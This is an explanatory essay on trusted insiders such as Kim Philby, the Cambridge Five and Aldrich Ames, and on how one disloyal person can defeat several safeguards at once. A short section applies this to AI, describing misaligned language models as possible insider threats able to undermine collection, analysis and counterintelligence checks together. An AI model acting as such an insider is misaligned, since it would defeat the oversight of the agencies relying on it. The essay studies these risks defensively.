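# Trusted insiders who compromised several intelligence functions at once, and what they suggest about relying on one AI

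## Intelligence work and the danger of one trusted insider

An intelligence service obtains information that other governments and armed groups want to hide, works out what it means, and tells its own government. This work has several functions. Collection means gathering information from human sources, intercepted messages, photographs and public records. Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies, and includes checking whether the service's own sources are genuine. Operations covers running agents and carrying out secret activities abroad. Analysts turn the collected material into assessments, liaison officers trade information with allied services, and senior officials advise the policymakers who have to act on the result.

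Intelligence services depend on trusted insiders, people who have been given legitimate access and whose work others accept without rechecking it, because nobody has time to redo a colleague's job. Some of these people turn out to be moles, officers of one service who secretly work for another. Moles copy documents, but a few have also held jobs in which they hunted spies, decided which sources to believe, or wrote the assessments that reached the top of government. When someone in such a job is disloyal, the service loses secrets and part of its ability to notice the betrayal.

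### How one report reaches a policymaker

The US government's public account of the intelligence process, *How the IC Works*, lists six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's briefing *The intelligence cycle* lists five and describes them as "a system of checks and balances". In practice, steps overlap or run backwards. But the idea of successive checks is still sound, because each person who handles a report can catch something the others cannot.

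In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a missile factory tells an officer of another country's intelligence service that the factory has begun to build a longer-range engine. The engineer is a source, a person outside the service who gives it information. The officer who meets him is his case officer.

The case officer has to separate what the engineer saw from what he heard and what he thinks. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, describes this as standard practice at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, whose reports must make the same distinctions. Even a good source may have only hearsay on some subjects. One of MI6's two most productive sources on Iraq before the 2003 war reported accurately on some subjects, but on stocks of chemical and biological agents he could only repeat what his contacts in Baghdad told him.

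But the case officer is a poor judge of the engineer's honesty, because he has spent months building a partnership with him. A former MI6 officer told Davies that this bond "tends to make sheep out of goats", meaning the officer comes to see a doubtful agent as a sound one. So somebody else should vet the engineer. The WMD Commission, a US presidential commission, investigated the failure of US intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. According to its 2005 *Case Study*, the operational side of a service must confirm that a source has the access he claims, test his reliability and motives, and make sure he is free from hostile control.

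Counterintelligence exists to answer that last question. Suppose the factory's security service has caught the engineer and sent him back to his meetings. He is now a controlled agent, meaning that the service he claims to be betraying chooses what he reports. He delivers feed material, a mixture of true and false information in which the true parts make the false parts more believable. The text of his reports may not reveal this. The evidence comes from how he explains his absences, whether he can answer a question that his controllers did not expect, or a source inside the security service that is running him.

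The report then goes to an analyst, who combines it with other material. *An Intelligence Community Primer* by the WMD Commission calls the incoming report "raw intelligence" and the analyst's product, which officials read, "finished intelligence". In the engineer's case, she might compare his account with satellite photographs of the test stand and with the factory's purchases abroad. She can catch a story that contradicts itself, an engine that would not work, or a junior employee who knows too much. The WMD Commission was firm that internal consistency, technical plausibility and fit with the source's claimed access are about as far as an analyst's checking can go. A competent controller can satisfy all of those tests because he knows what the factory really makes, so good analysis cannot replace a missing counterintelligence check.

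An allied service may see the report too. It might know the engineer under another name, or have its own source in the same building. If that second source agrees, and the two sources do not share an origin, a controller or a reason to err, the services have independent corroboration. If the ally's source is the same engineer, or another agent of the same controller, the agreement is worthless but looks identical to independent corroboration. The service also receives information from the ally's sources, whom it may never meet. The WMD Commission did not accept this as an excuse for leaving a source unchecked, noting that the CIA's operations directorate routinely tries to judge the credibility of sources it cannot reach.

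The last check is the policymaker, who cannot test the engine story but can ask how much evidence supports it and send the service back for more. That check works only if the service is candid. The WMD Commission criticised the President's Daily Brief, the short morning summary for the White House, on this point, because a run of articles on one topic feels like mounting confirmation even when every article relies on the same source. A president who reads about the engine on five mornings may believe that five people have reported it.

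### Three positions

The damage that one person can do along this route depends on where he or she stands.

Some insiders run a safeguard against spying. Kim Philby, a senior MI6 officer, spied for the Soviet Union while he headed the section responsible for counterintelligence against the Soviets. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence. A person in such a job learns whom his colleagues suspect, possibly including himself, and can steer an inquiry elsewhere or let it lapse. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) adds that Philby later served in Washington as MI6's chief liaison to US intelligence. He could see what his own service suspected and what its closest partner believed, so two functions that should have checked each other both depended on him.

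Other insiders write the intelligence assessments themselves. Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, while she spied for Cuba. An analyst in that position can mislead her readers without disabling an alarm, because she chooses which reports deserve weight and how confident the wording should be, and most readers never see the material she left out. The position also gives her access to secrets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) lists the identities of covert US agents among the information Montes could see.

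Several intelligence functions can also depend on one outside source. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball supplied virtually all of the US information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities, and the WMD Commission concluded that he was a fabricator. He was not strictly an insider, since he held no post in any Western service and never saw its files. He mattered because collectors passed on his reports, analysts built on them, and leaders then made public statements based on the analysis.

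These positions call for different defences. Stricter vetting of staff might have stopped Philby or Montes but would have done nothing about Curveball. Better vetting of sources would have exposed Curveball sooner, but it does little when the mole is in charge of the vetting. Having a second team of analysts write a rival assessment helps when an author slants the analysis, but much less if both teams rely on the same bad source.

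### Common-mode failure

In each of these positions, several safeguards can come to depend on one person. The danger is what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing. For example, a flood can disable both of a hospital's backup generators if they are in the same basement.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. The numbers are invented, and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a service has a traitor somewhere in its ranks and four ways of finding him: a polygraph, a review of his finances, an audit of the files he opens, and an inquiry into operations that went wrong. Each check misses a traitor 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all four miss him is

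0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 cases.

Now put one person in charge of all four, and suppose there is a 2% chance that this person is disloyal and disables them. When he is disloyal, every check fails. When he is loyal, which is 98% of the time, the old figure applies. The joint failure rate becomes

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0201,

or about 2%. That is some 200 times higher than before, although no single check has become any worse at its job.

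A few variations on the same invented numbers show which remedies would help.

| Arrangement | Chance that every check misses the traitor |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| One person runs all four | 2.01% (about 1 in 50) |
| One person runs all four, and each check now misses only 1% of traitors | 2.00% (about 1 in 50) |
| One person runs all four, and an outsider runs a fifth check that misses 10% | 0.20% (about 1 in 500) |
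| Two people run two checks each | 0.09% (about 1 in 1,100) |

Making every check ten times better barely reduces the risk, because nearly all of it now comes from the person in charge. One mediocre check outside his control cuts the risk tenfold. Dividing the four checks between two people cuts it further, provided that their loyalties are independent of each other. They may not be, since a foreign service with one recruit inside may use him to find a second.

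This result depends heavily on the assumed 2%. The person in charge adds more risk than the four checks already carry unless his chance of being disloyal is 1 in 10,000 or lower. No one knows the true rate for any service, and it may be well below 2%. The example also assumes that a disloyal chief can disable every check without drawing attention, which a cautious mole might not dare to try. The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 for the four checks is surely too low, because loyal colleagues share training, files and assumptions and tend to miss the same things. The difference in risk between the two arrangements is therefore probably less than 200-fold in any real service, but it is hard to dispute that putting one person in charge of all four checks adds risk.

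The shared weakness can also be an assumption, which can make warnings fail together even when everyone involved is loyal. Graves recalls the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, but its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack before it had gained air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. They discounted each warning because of this same assumption.

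Services can also drift into this arrangement for sensible reasons. MI6 once kept the staff who validated reports, its Requirements side, separate from the Production side that ran agents, and the two had roughly equal representation on the board. Davies describes how that separation gradually ended. In 1979 MI6 merged the two under one director because its chiefs thought Requirements had become too small to be a directorate. It was also moving validators into the same offices as the people whose agents they judged. After the Cold War, budget cuts eliminated a quarter of the staff and 40% of senior posts, and MI6 placed the validators directly under the managers of operations. Some older officers worried about independence. Others thought validators who sat near the case officers would know the agents better and might spot a fabricator sooner. Davies, who was studying MI6 in the 1990s, admits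 that he too overlooked what the last change meant for quality control.

In September 2002, MI6 issued two reports on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons from what it called a "new source on trial". The first reassured the officials drafting the British government's public dossier on Iraq. MI6 withdrew both reports in July 2003, after losing faith in the chain of people behind them. The Butler Review, the official British inquiry of 2004, partly blamed weak validation, and Davies ties that weakness to the long decline of Requirements. The link is plausible but not proven. MI6's four main sources on Iraq were reliable overall, and its reports carried a warning about one doubtful subsource. Urgent demand for intelligence before a war might also have strained an independent staff.

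### Where AI comes in

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots can read documents, write reports and, with the right permissions, act on a computer network. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it is malicious or working for a foreign power. Researchers have seen such behaviour mostly in artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues, who work on AI risk, caution that a model that misbehaves in a test will not necessarily do so in use.

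The AI company Anthropic described language models as possible insider threats in 2025, and a year later Graves compared them with Philby, Hanssen and the CIA mole Aldrich Ames. The comparison is appealing because an agency that buys a single model might use it to sort incoming reports, draft assessments, and watch staff accounts for signs of espionage. Those are jobs in collection, analysis and counterintelligence, and a fault in the model could affect all three at once.

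The history of people like Philby, Montes and Curveball may not apply to giving one AI model many roles. That depends largely on what caused the damage. If it came mainly from how many functions depended on one person, the same danger should exist with any trusted system in that position, however it works internally. But the cases may have little relevance to a machine if the damage came mainly from things specific to human spies, such as a handler in Moscow, a grievance, or twenty years of practised lying.

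## Kim Philby and the Cambridge Five

Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean, Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross all studied at Cambridge University, then worked for the British government and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union between the 1930s and the early 1950s. Historians call them the Cambridge Five. They knew one another and sometimes conspired together, but mostly worked separately. Dunton (2025), in *Confessions from the Cambridge Five*, therefore considers it misleading to call them a spy ring, as many accounts do.

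Dunton was introducing more than 100 files from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which the UK National Archives released on 14 January 2025. They include 21 files on Philby and 22 each on Blunt and Cairncross. The files contain first-hand accounts of how three of the spies confessed, Reuters reported in *Secret UK files detailing confessions of Cambridge Five spies released* (2025).

### Recruitment and careers

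In the mid-1930s Soviet intelligence began to recruit bright young communists from leading universities. In *The Soviet threat between the wars*, the MI5 historian Andrew explains that it told them to break with other communists and make their careers in government. Hale (2020) dates Philby's recruitment to 1934 in *Espionage, Double-Dealing and Mystery*. Cairncross, however, told MI5 that the Russians recruited him in 1936, soon after he joined the Foreign Office.

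Other universities also had communists, but *Spying (in)spires*, a study of why Oxford produced no comparable group, attributes the difference mainly to particular people. The Cambridge don Maurice Dobb was an intellectual leader for left-wing students, the Soviet recruiter Arnold Deutsch put more effort and skill into Cambridge, and the five strengthened one another's commitment. Their loyalties therefore had a common origin, even if they worked separately.

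The British check on new staff was weak against the Soviet strategy. The Cipher Brief's *A Cold War Spy Dossier Revealed* describes the system, known as negative vetting, in which MI5 searched its own records for a candidate's name and raised no objection if it found nothing. It would find nothing on a student who had stayed away from the Communist Party. All five passed, and applying to several departments did not expose them because every department relied on the same search. The government began actively investigating candidates' backgrounds only after the five came to light.

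Burnett (2021), in *How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall*, lists where each man worked.

| Spy | Employers | What the posts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Philby | Special Operations Executive (wartime sabotage), MI6 | Counterintelligence, operations, liaison |
| Burgess | MI6, Special Operations Executive, MI5, Foreign Office | Operations, diplomacy |
| Maclean | Foreign Office | Diplomacy and advice to ministers |
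| Blunt | MI5 | Counterintelligence |
| Cairncross | Foreign Office, Treasury, the codebreaking service, MI6, Ministry of Supply | Intercepted messages, finance, weapons supply |

Philby joined MI6 in 1940 and worked on counter-espionage. By the end of the war he headed Section 9, which dealt with the Soviet Union. Blunt joined MI5 in June 1940 and also ran an agent, Leo Long, in military intelligence. For much of the war the Soviet Union had an agent in each service, so an MI6 officer who became suspicious could not be sure that the person he reported to in MI5 was loyal.

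### Moscow's distrust of its own spies

The quantity of material began to worry its recipients. In 1943, according to Andrew's *MI5 in World War II*, Soviet intelligence headquarters concluded that Blunt and the other four must be part of a British deception. It did not finally accept their reports as genuine until a few months before the Normandy landings of June 1944.

The suspicion was mistaken but understandable, because Britain was doing the same thing to Germany. During the war, MI5 turned 120 German agents and used them to pass false information to Berlin, in an operation it called the Double Cross System. The most successful of them, a Catalan businessman codenamed GARBO, convinced the Germans that he had 28 productive sub-agents. He then helped persuade them that the main landings would come near Calais. A Soviet officer reading Blunt's reports had to consider that Blunt might be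 deceiving Moscow in the same way.

Ben Macintyre, a biographer of Philby quoted in Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, thinks the quality, quantity and consistency of the five spies' reports made Moscow suspicious of them. The five were also not independent of one another, since they came from one university and had been friends or contacts for years. A service that controlled one of them might have controlled them all. Moscow was right to doubt that their agreement proved anything, but it went further and treated the agreement as evidence of a plot. Its officers also disbelieved Philby's account of how he had entered British intelligence, although The New York Review of Books notes that dozens of others had joined in much the same way after the fall of France.

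Some Soviet officers never quite gave up the idea that Philby was really working for the British. Hale mentions a group of them inside the KGB, as Soviet intelligence was later called, led by a counterintelligence officer named Elena Modrzhinskaya. Out of caution, the Soviet Union spent months discounting true information from inside an ally's government.

### The Volkov affair

Konstantin Volkov was officially the Soviet vice-consul in Istanbul. On 27 August 1945 he wrote to his British counterpart, a diplomat named Page, and asked for a meeting. Hale, who reconstructs the affair from memoirs and earlier histories, says that Page lost the letter and forgot about it. On 4 September Volkov came to the British consulate with his wife. He said he was really the deputy chief of Soviet intelligence in Turkey and wanted to defect.

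Volkov later brought written terms, asking for £50,000 and asylum in Britain in return for the names of 314 Soviet agents in Turkey and 250 in Britain. Channel 4's *How MI6 failed to spot the mole in its ranks*, which draws on released files, adds that he promised to expose two moles in the Foreign Office and seven in British intelligence, including one doing the job of a section head in the counter-espionage service in London. Spartacus Educational's *Konstantin Volkov* reproduces a different account from the diplomat who interpreted for him. The diplomat remembered a price of £27,500 and only three agents in Britain, but one of the three was again the head of a counter-espionage organisation.

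Volkov warned that the Russians were reading British diplomatic ciphers, so he insisted that the consulate write to London only by diplomatic bag, which was slow. The British ambassador in Ankara added to the delay because he disliked spies and wanted any such business handled through London. MI6's station chief in Istanbul, Cyril Machray, could have hidden the couple and moved them to Britain, but nobody told him about the offer until Philby arrived.

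In London the consulate's report went to Stewart Menzies, the chief of MI6, who gave it to Philby. Philby was the obvious choice by role, because his anti-Soviet section handled approaches by Soviet intelligence officers. But according to the report, a section head in counter-espionage was a Soviet agent, and Philby was one of the few men who fitted that description. Hale observes that those responsible never explained why he was given the report.

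Philby soon had an urgent meeting with Boris Krotov, his Soviet controller. He also persuaded Menzies to send him to Istanbul to interview Volkov, which meant no one else would question the defector first. He arrived between 26 and 28 September. On about 1 and 2 October, he and Page telephoned the Soviet consulate and asked for Volkov, without success. Soviet officers had sedated Volkov and his wife and carried them on stretchers to an aircraft. In Moscow, their captors tortured and executed them.

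Philby then wrote the report on what had gone wrong. He maintained that Volkov must have changed his mind, and Menzies accepted this. Another possible explanation was that someone at the consulate had spoken Volkov's name on a telephone line that the Russians were tapping. Philby later wrote in his memoirs that the possibility of someone tipping off Moscow was not worth including in the report. He had received the warning, managed the response to it and explained its failure, so nobody independent of him examined any stage of the case.

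The dates in the published accounts conflict. Hale writes that Volkov delivered his written terms nine days after 4 September, which would be the 13th, but that the consulate's report reached London on the 9th. If the report contained those terms, it must have arrived later than he says. Historians also disagree about whether the abduction took place two days before Philby reached Turkey or a few hours before his second telephone call. In either case, Philby had seen the report before the abduction.

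A loyal officer might also have lost Volkov, given the forgotten letter, the slow diplomatic bag and the tapped telephone. But a loyal officer would have treated the loss as a clue. Volkov's description of a section head in London was still on file after he disappeared, and someone could have listed the men it fitted.

For a long time, the case that Philby had betrayed Volkov rested on inference and on accounts from the Soviet side. Hale, writing before the transcripts were released in 2025, could only call Philby's denial "almost certainly" a lie. Dunton reports from the transcripts that Philby briefly admitted passing information about Volkov to the Russians. The Foreign Office's file on the case for 1945 to 1950 has been open since October 2015, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry *Konstantin Volkov, Vice-Consul, Soviet Embassy, Istanbul*, but the entry for the 1951 to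 1955 file describes it as closed and retained by the department.

### Istanbul and Washington

In February 1947 Philby returned to Istanbul as MI6's station chief, under diplomatic cover. The city was the service's main southern base for work against the Soviet Union and the communist Balkans, so he now ran operations as well as having access to counterintelligence. One of his projects sent two young Georgian exiles, both born in Paris, across the Turkish border to find out whether a resistance network could survive in Soviet Georgia. Shots followed within minutes. One man fell, and no one heard from the other again. Hale thinks it extremely likely that Philby betrayed them, but acknowledges there is no clear evidence. Much of what historians know about these years comes from Philby's memoirs, which say very little about what he told his Soviet controllers.

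In the summer of 1948 he also interviewed at length Ismail Akhmedov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had defected to the Turks six years earlier, but little came of it. MI6 had again relied on Philby to handle a Soviet defector, and he had more reason than any other officer to waste what the defector knew.

Philby moved to Washington in September 1949 as MI6's chief representative in America and its liaison with the CIA, which gave him access to American secrets as well as British ones. He also became one of the few people who knew of an investigation into a Soviet spy at the British embassy. The evidence came from Venona, a joint American and British effort to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams. Burnett found that within a month of arriving, Philby was asking whether investigators were concentrating too much on junior staff and known communists.

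That was good advice, and it pointed towards diplomats like Maclean. Philby may have thought it safer to look helpful than to misdirect the inquiry. A mole in such a position does not need to sabotage anything, since he can watch how close the investigators are getting. He also may not have been Moscow's only source on American codebreaking. Coldspur's *Dick White's Devilish Plot*, a post on an independent researcher's blog, points out that William Weisband, another Soviet spy, had worked in US signals intelligence since 1942.

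By the spring of 1951 the investigators had identified Maclean. The Foreign Office placed him under surveillance in London from 23 April. On 16 May a badly drafted telegram led Philby to believe that officials would question Maclean soon after 23 May. Soviet intelligence officers in London therefore decided that the likely date was Monday 28 May and planned an escape before then. The officials in charge were actually considering dates between 18 and 25 June. MI5 wrote to Washington on 25 May with a provisional date of 19 June, but Maclean and Burgess left England that night.

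Philby's liaison post let him warn Maclean, but London had sent Washington only short updates, so he did not know enough to time the warning well. Compartmentation, the practice of limiting each person's access to what their task requires, did not prevent the escape, but it forced Philby to guess the timing.

Burgess's departure did Philby more harm than the telegram. Burgess had been living in Philby's house in Washington and, according to The Cipher Brief, had promised not to leave with Maclean, because his friendship with Philby would make Philby a suspect. Until Burgess left, investigators had suspected only Maclean. MI6 recalled Philby to London, and inquiries into Blunt and Cairncross followed. Burnett reckons that within a year none of the five was of any use to Moscow.

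### The landings in Albania

Philby's other task in Washington concerned Albania. In June 1949, according to Cold War Conversations' *CIA and MI6 Covert Action in Communist Albania*, Britain and the United States secretly agreed to use exiled Albanians against Enver Hoxha's communist government. According to an old newspaper article in the CIA's files, Philby coordinated the British and American halves of the operation. Albanian security forces killed or captured many of the men who went in.

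For decades most writers blamed Philby for the Albanian disaster. In *Secrets of the murderous Albanian betrayal now revealed*, Marks reported in 1984 on a book in which Nicholas Bethell treated it as Philby's greatest coup. Marks wrote that several thousand Albanians were executed or sent to forced labour. Hale takes a similar view, and notes that Philby later admitted his part and said he had no regrets.

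The strongest challenge to the idea that Philby doomed the Albanian landings comes from the historian Stephen Long, who has worked through thousands of pages of CIA records. In *Anglo-American Covert Action in Albania*, Long (2024) argues that writers have widely overstated Philby's role and that casualties were lower than they commonly claim. He also thinks the operation was meant to harass Hoxha's government rather than overthrow it, which makes its results look less like a catastrophe. SpyTalk's review of the book also treats the story of Philby's decisive role as a myth. Long found that Italian naval intelligence had mapped the exile networks before the first agent crossed the border, so knowledge of the operation had spread well beyond London and Washington. The Albanian government's own actions also shaped the outcome.

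The timing supports Long. Philby lost his access in mid-1951, but the operation continued with little success until at least 1953, so fresh information from him cannot explain the failures of those last two years. Given his position and his own admission, he very probably betrayed the landings, but it is much less certain that they would have succeeded if he had been loyal. He also had reason to exaggerate, since he was living in Moscow as a celebrated spy when he made the admission.

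The evidence against Philby is more direct in the case of Ukraine. In an RFE/RL interview, *Cambridge Historian Writes Definitive History Of Britain's MI5*, Andrew said that Philby gave Moscow the coordinates of fighters parachuting into Ukraine, and that Soviet forces picked them up. The Albanian case matters for any damage assessment (the inquiry after a betrayal into what was lost and which past judgments no longer hold) because investigators who know that a traitor had access to a failed operation can easily stop looking for its other faults.

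### Twelve years without a confession

MI5 suspected Philby almost at once. Dick White, its head of counterintelligence, questioned him in the summer of 1951, and Philby suggested that Burgess must have overheard something and warned Maclean. The new files show that he also offered MI5 information suggesting that his two missing friends were Soviet spies. In The Cipher Brief's view, he never told the KGB he had done this. He had to resign from MI6 that July. On 12 December the barrister Helenus Milmo interrogated him for MI5. The transcript runs to 89 pages. Philby often had no answer, as Dunton notes, but he did not confess.

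Without a confession, MI5 had no case it could take to court. The decrypted telegrams had exposed Maclean, but such evidence was secret, and any competent defence lawyer could attack it. Against Philby, MI5 had a friendship, an opportunity and some poor answers. As an experienced intelligence officer, he knew this as well as his interrogators did.

Even the match with Volkov's description remained unsettled. In the autumn of 1951 the head of the CIA, Walter Bedell Smith, believed that MI5 was now confident Philby was the man Volkov had meant. The MI5 officer Guy Liddell wrote in his diary on 1 October that Bedell Smith must have misunderstood, according to Coldspur's *Sid said, ‘I hate conspiracy theories.’*

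MI5, the FBI and the CIA thought Philby guilty, but many of his old colleagues at MI6 refused to believe it, partly because he had the right education and social background and was good company. In 1955 the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, cleared him in the House of Commons. In August 1956 Philby went to Beirut as a newspaper correspondent and did some work for MI6 again there.

In the early 1960s, new evidence came from outside both services. Flora Solomon, who had known Philby before the war, told the authorities that he had once tried to recruit her for the Soviet Union. She was a Zionist, and his articles about Israel had angered her. Her testimony did not depend on a decrypt, a defector or his colleagues' judgment of him, and no one at MI6 could dismiss it out of friendship.

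MI6 then sent one of those friends, Nicholas Elliott, to confront him. Elliott reached Beirut on 10 January 1963 and offered Philby immunity from prosecution in return for the truth. Philby's typed statement is dated the following day and covers only 1932 to 1940. In conversation he said that he had spied from 1934 until 1946 and then stopped, for reasons he never properly explained. The admission about Volkov did him little harm, since it fell within those years. The claim to have stopped in 1946 was a lie that concealed everything he had done for Moscow in Istanbul and Washington. According to ABC News' *Queen Elizabeth II wasn't told about Soviet spy in her palace*, he told Elliott that he had felt great loyalty to MI6, but that "the overruling inspiration was the other side". On 23 January he fled to Moscow, where he died in 1988.

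Macintyre concludes that MI6 let Philby go to avoid an embarrassing trial. Others suggest that British intelligence had known about him for years and was using him to mislead the Russians. The New York Review of Books describes one such theory, by S. J. Hamrick, in which a few British officers ran the deception without telling their own government. Hale rejects the related claim that MI6 had authorised Philby's contacts with Moscow, since Philby would have been most unlikely to seek refuge with the KGB if he had been deceiving it. The released files will probably not end the argument, because Coldspur's *Special Bulletin* contends that they are not Philby's actual MI5 personal file.

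The other two confessions took another year. MI5 had found Cairncross's name in Maclean's office calendar and interviewed him in August 1951, when he said that his politics were close to those of *The Economist*. Blunt had served in MI5 during the war and knew how its interviews worked. Both men confessed after an MI5 officer, Arthur Martin, promised immunity, Cairncross in Ohio on 16 February 1964 and Blunt in London on 23 April. The Cipher Brief places Blunt's confession in February too, but Dunton takes the April date from Martin's own account.

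MI5 had now identified all five men without realizing it. Information from a Soviet defector seemed to show that Cairncross was not the fifth man, so the search continued. Martin and his colleague Peter Wright came to believe that Roger Hollis, the head of MI5, was a Soviet agent, but Andrew thinks Hollis was probably the only officer in wartime MI5 who had suspected Blunt. Philby's betrayal also badly shook his old friend James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence. The British hunt ended the careers of innocent officials, and at least one suspect killed himself. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, an MI6 agent inside the KGB, confirmed that the fifth man was Cairncross, whom MI5 had first questioned some thirty years before.

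## Aldrich Ames and the reports from KGB-controlled agents

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994. Like Philby, he spied for the country that his section was supposed to watch. Unlike Philby, he had no communist past, he did it for money, and few of his colleagues admired him. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), which draws heavily on a longer report by the CIA's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within.

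Ames did damage in two stages. He first gave the KGB the names of the CIA's best Soviet sources, and the agency lost nearly all of them. Agents under KGB control then supplied some of the intelligence the lost sources could no longer provide. CIA officers who knew or suspected that the KGB controlled these agents still passed on their reports, in some cases as far as the White House, without warning readers. The second stage became public only in late 1995.

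### The officer who vetted Soviet sources

In September 1983 Ames returned from Mexico City to head the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations at CIA headquarters. The branch belonged to the Soviet and East European Division, which recruited Soviet officials as spies. Ames assessed whether sources were genuine, whether cases had security problems, and whether the KGB might have discovered an agent. Because he needed the files for this work, he had access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers anywhere in the world.

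Ames's record should have kept him out of the job. In Mexico a supervisor had recommended that headquarters assess him for alcohol abuse. In the 1970s he had left a briefcase of classified papers about a Soviet source on a New York subway train. But the manager who asked for him in 1983 had worked with him in New York, where he had done well, and nobody told his new superiors about the drinking. Counterintelligence staff later recommended moving him to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry a Colombian, Rosario Casas, who had been a paid CIA source in Mexico City. The head of operations accepted the recommendation, but Ames stayed in the job.

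In March 1984 Ames took on a second task, meeting some Soviet diplomats in Washington on behalf of a CIA field office that was looking for possible sources among them. The field office, the FBI and his immediate supervisor all approved. Senior managers in his division later said they had not known about the meetings and would have forbidden them because of what he knew. The two jobs together gave him access to secrets and an official reason to meet Soviet diplomats for lunch.

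### The disclosures of June 1985

By early 1985 Ames was worried about money. He had taken on about $33,000 in credit card and other debts in his divorce, and owed his first wife another $12,600 in instalments. On 16 April he walked into the Soviet embassy and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. In it he asked for $50,000 and described two or three Soviets who had offered their services to the CIA.

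The CIA believed the KGB controlled all of these volunteers, so Ames thought he was selling the KGB information it already had. He later said he had planned a single confidence trick. But he went on to tell the KGB that the CIA had seen through the volunteers. This was more useful to the KGB than their names, because it showed which of its false agents had failed the CIA's tests.

The KGB paid Ames on 17 May. On 13 June, unprompted and with no promise of more money, he wrapped between five and seven pounds of cables in plastic bags and carried them out of headquarters, where guards no longer checked packages. He handed them to Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat he was officially cultivating. The papers identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources reporting on the Soviet Union.

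Ames never fully explained this second step. He told the Senate committee's chairman that he had felt as if he were sleepwalking, though he was sure he could now have as much money as he wanted. He also admitted that he exposed some of the sources before they could expose him, because they worked inside Soviet intelligence and might learn that the KGB had a new agent in the CIA. Ames could search the files for people who might one day betray him, whereas Philby had to deal with Volkov when Volkov happened to turn up.

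Other Americans were also betraying these sources. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee, had already begun talking to the KGB, and Robert Hanssen at the FBI gave Moscow some of the same names. An arrest therefore does not always show whose information caused it. On 13 June, for example, the KGB stopped a CIA officer in the Soviet Union from meeting a source whom Ames was betraying in Washington that day, but Howard had probably identified the source earlier.

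### Yurchenko and Howard

On 1 August 1985 a KGB colonel, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected to the United States. The CIA chose Ames as one of the three officers to question him. Ames questioned him 20 times in August and September, sometimes alone, and told the KGB everything Yurchenko said. As in the Volkov affair, the mole got access to the defector because handling defectors was a natural part of his job. There is no sign that Yurchenko knew about Ames, but if he had, Ames could have been the first to hear it.

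Yurchenko did know about a former CIA employee whom the KGB called "Robert", and his interrogators soon realised that this was Howard. The CIA had hired Howard in 1981, briefed him on operations in Moscow to prepare him for a post there, and dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions in a polygraph test. While Yurchenko was talking in Washington, the KGB met Howard in Vienna and warned him that an officer who knew of his case was missing, which it could tell without help from Ames. Howard evaded FBI surveillance on 21 September and settled in the Soviet Union. In November Yurchenko changed his mind and returned there, and no evidence has emerged that Ames was directly involved in his return.

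Howard's exposure gave Ames good cover. The CIA had just found a traitor who knew about its Moscow operations, so when sources in Moscow began to disappear, it could attribute the losses to him. But during the autumn Soviet authorities arrested and later executed three of the CIA's most valuable sources, and Howard had known nothing about any of them. By the end of the year the division understood that he could not have caused all the losses. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA lost more than 20 operations in this period, and Howard could plausibly explain fewer than half.

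The speed of the arrests also confused the CIA. Its counterintelligence specialists assumed that the KGB would protect a source at headquarters by leaving most of the agents he named at liberty for a while. Because the KGB was arresting them all at once, some officers doubted that it had such a source. They treated a sensible idea of how the KGB ought to behave as evidence of what it was doing. Ames's handlers agreed that a source should be protected in this way. They apologised to him for the danger and said their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

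### The search for other explanations

From late 1985 the CIA considered three explanations for its losses: mistakes by the sources or the officers running them, KGB access to the agency's communications or Moscow offices, and a mole. Over the next six years its investigators followed a series of leads that had nothing to do with Ames.

| Explanation or lead | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Howard had betrayed the sources | From August 1985 | Explained some of the losses |
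| Each case had failed through its own mistakes | From late 1985 | Never entirely rejected, and the KGB planted evidence for it |
| The KGB was reading CIA messages | Late 1985 | Test messages drew no visible reaction |
| A Marine guard, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy | Early 1987 to August 1987 | Most of the investigators gave it up |
| A division employee was spending more than his salary | 1988–89 | His wife or other relation by marriage had provided an inheritance |
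| The KGB had a recruit in an office with no access to the lost cases | Mid-1980s to 1990 | A review of more than 90 employees found no link to the losses |
| A defector described a CIA officer recruited in the 1970s | August 1990, for over a year | Officials judged the lead unreliable |
| A CIA officer abroad reported a Soviet-born mole | October 1991 | He had probably invented it |

The KGB deliberately caused some of the confusion. It spread word among its own staff that Howard was to blame. It told false stories about earlier arrests to people it knew were working for the CIA, let them report the stories, and then arrested them too. It also made one prisoner contact someone in the United States so that the FBI would think he was free. Soviet officials meeting CIA officers hinted that some sources had been caught through carelessness.

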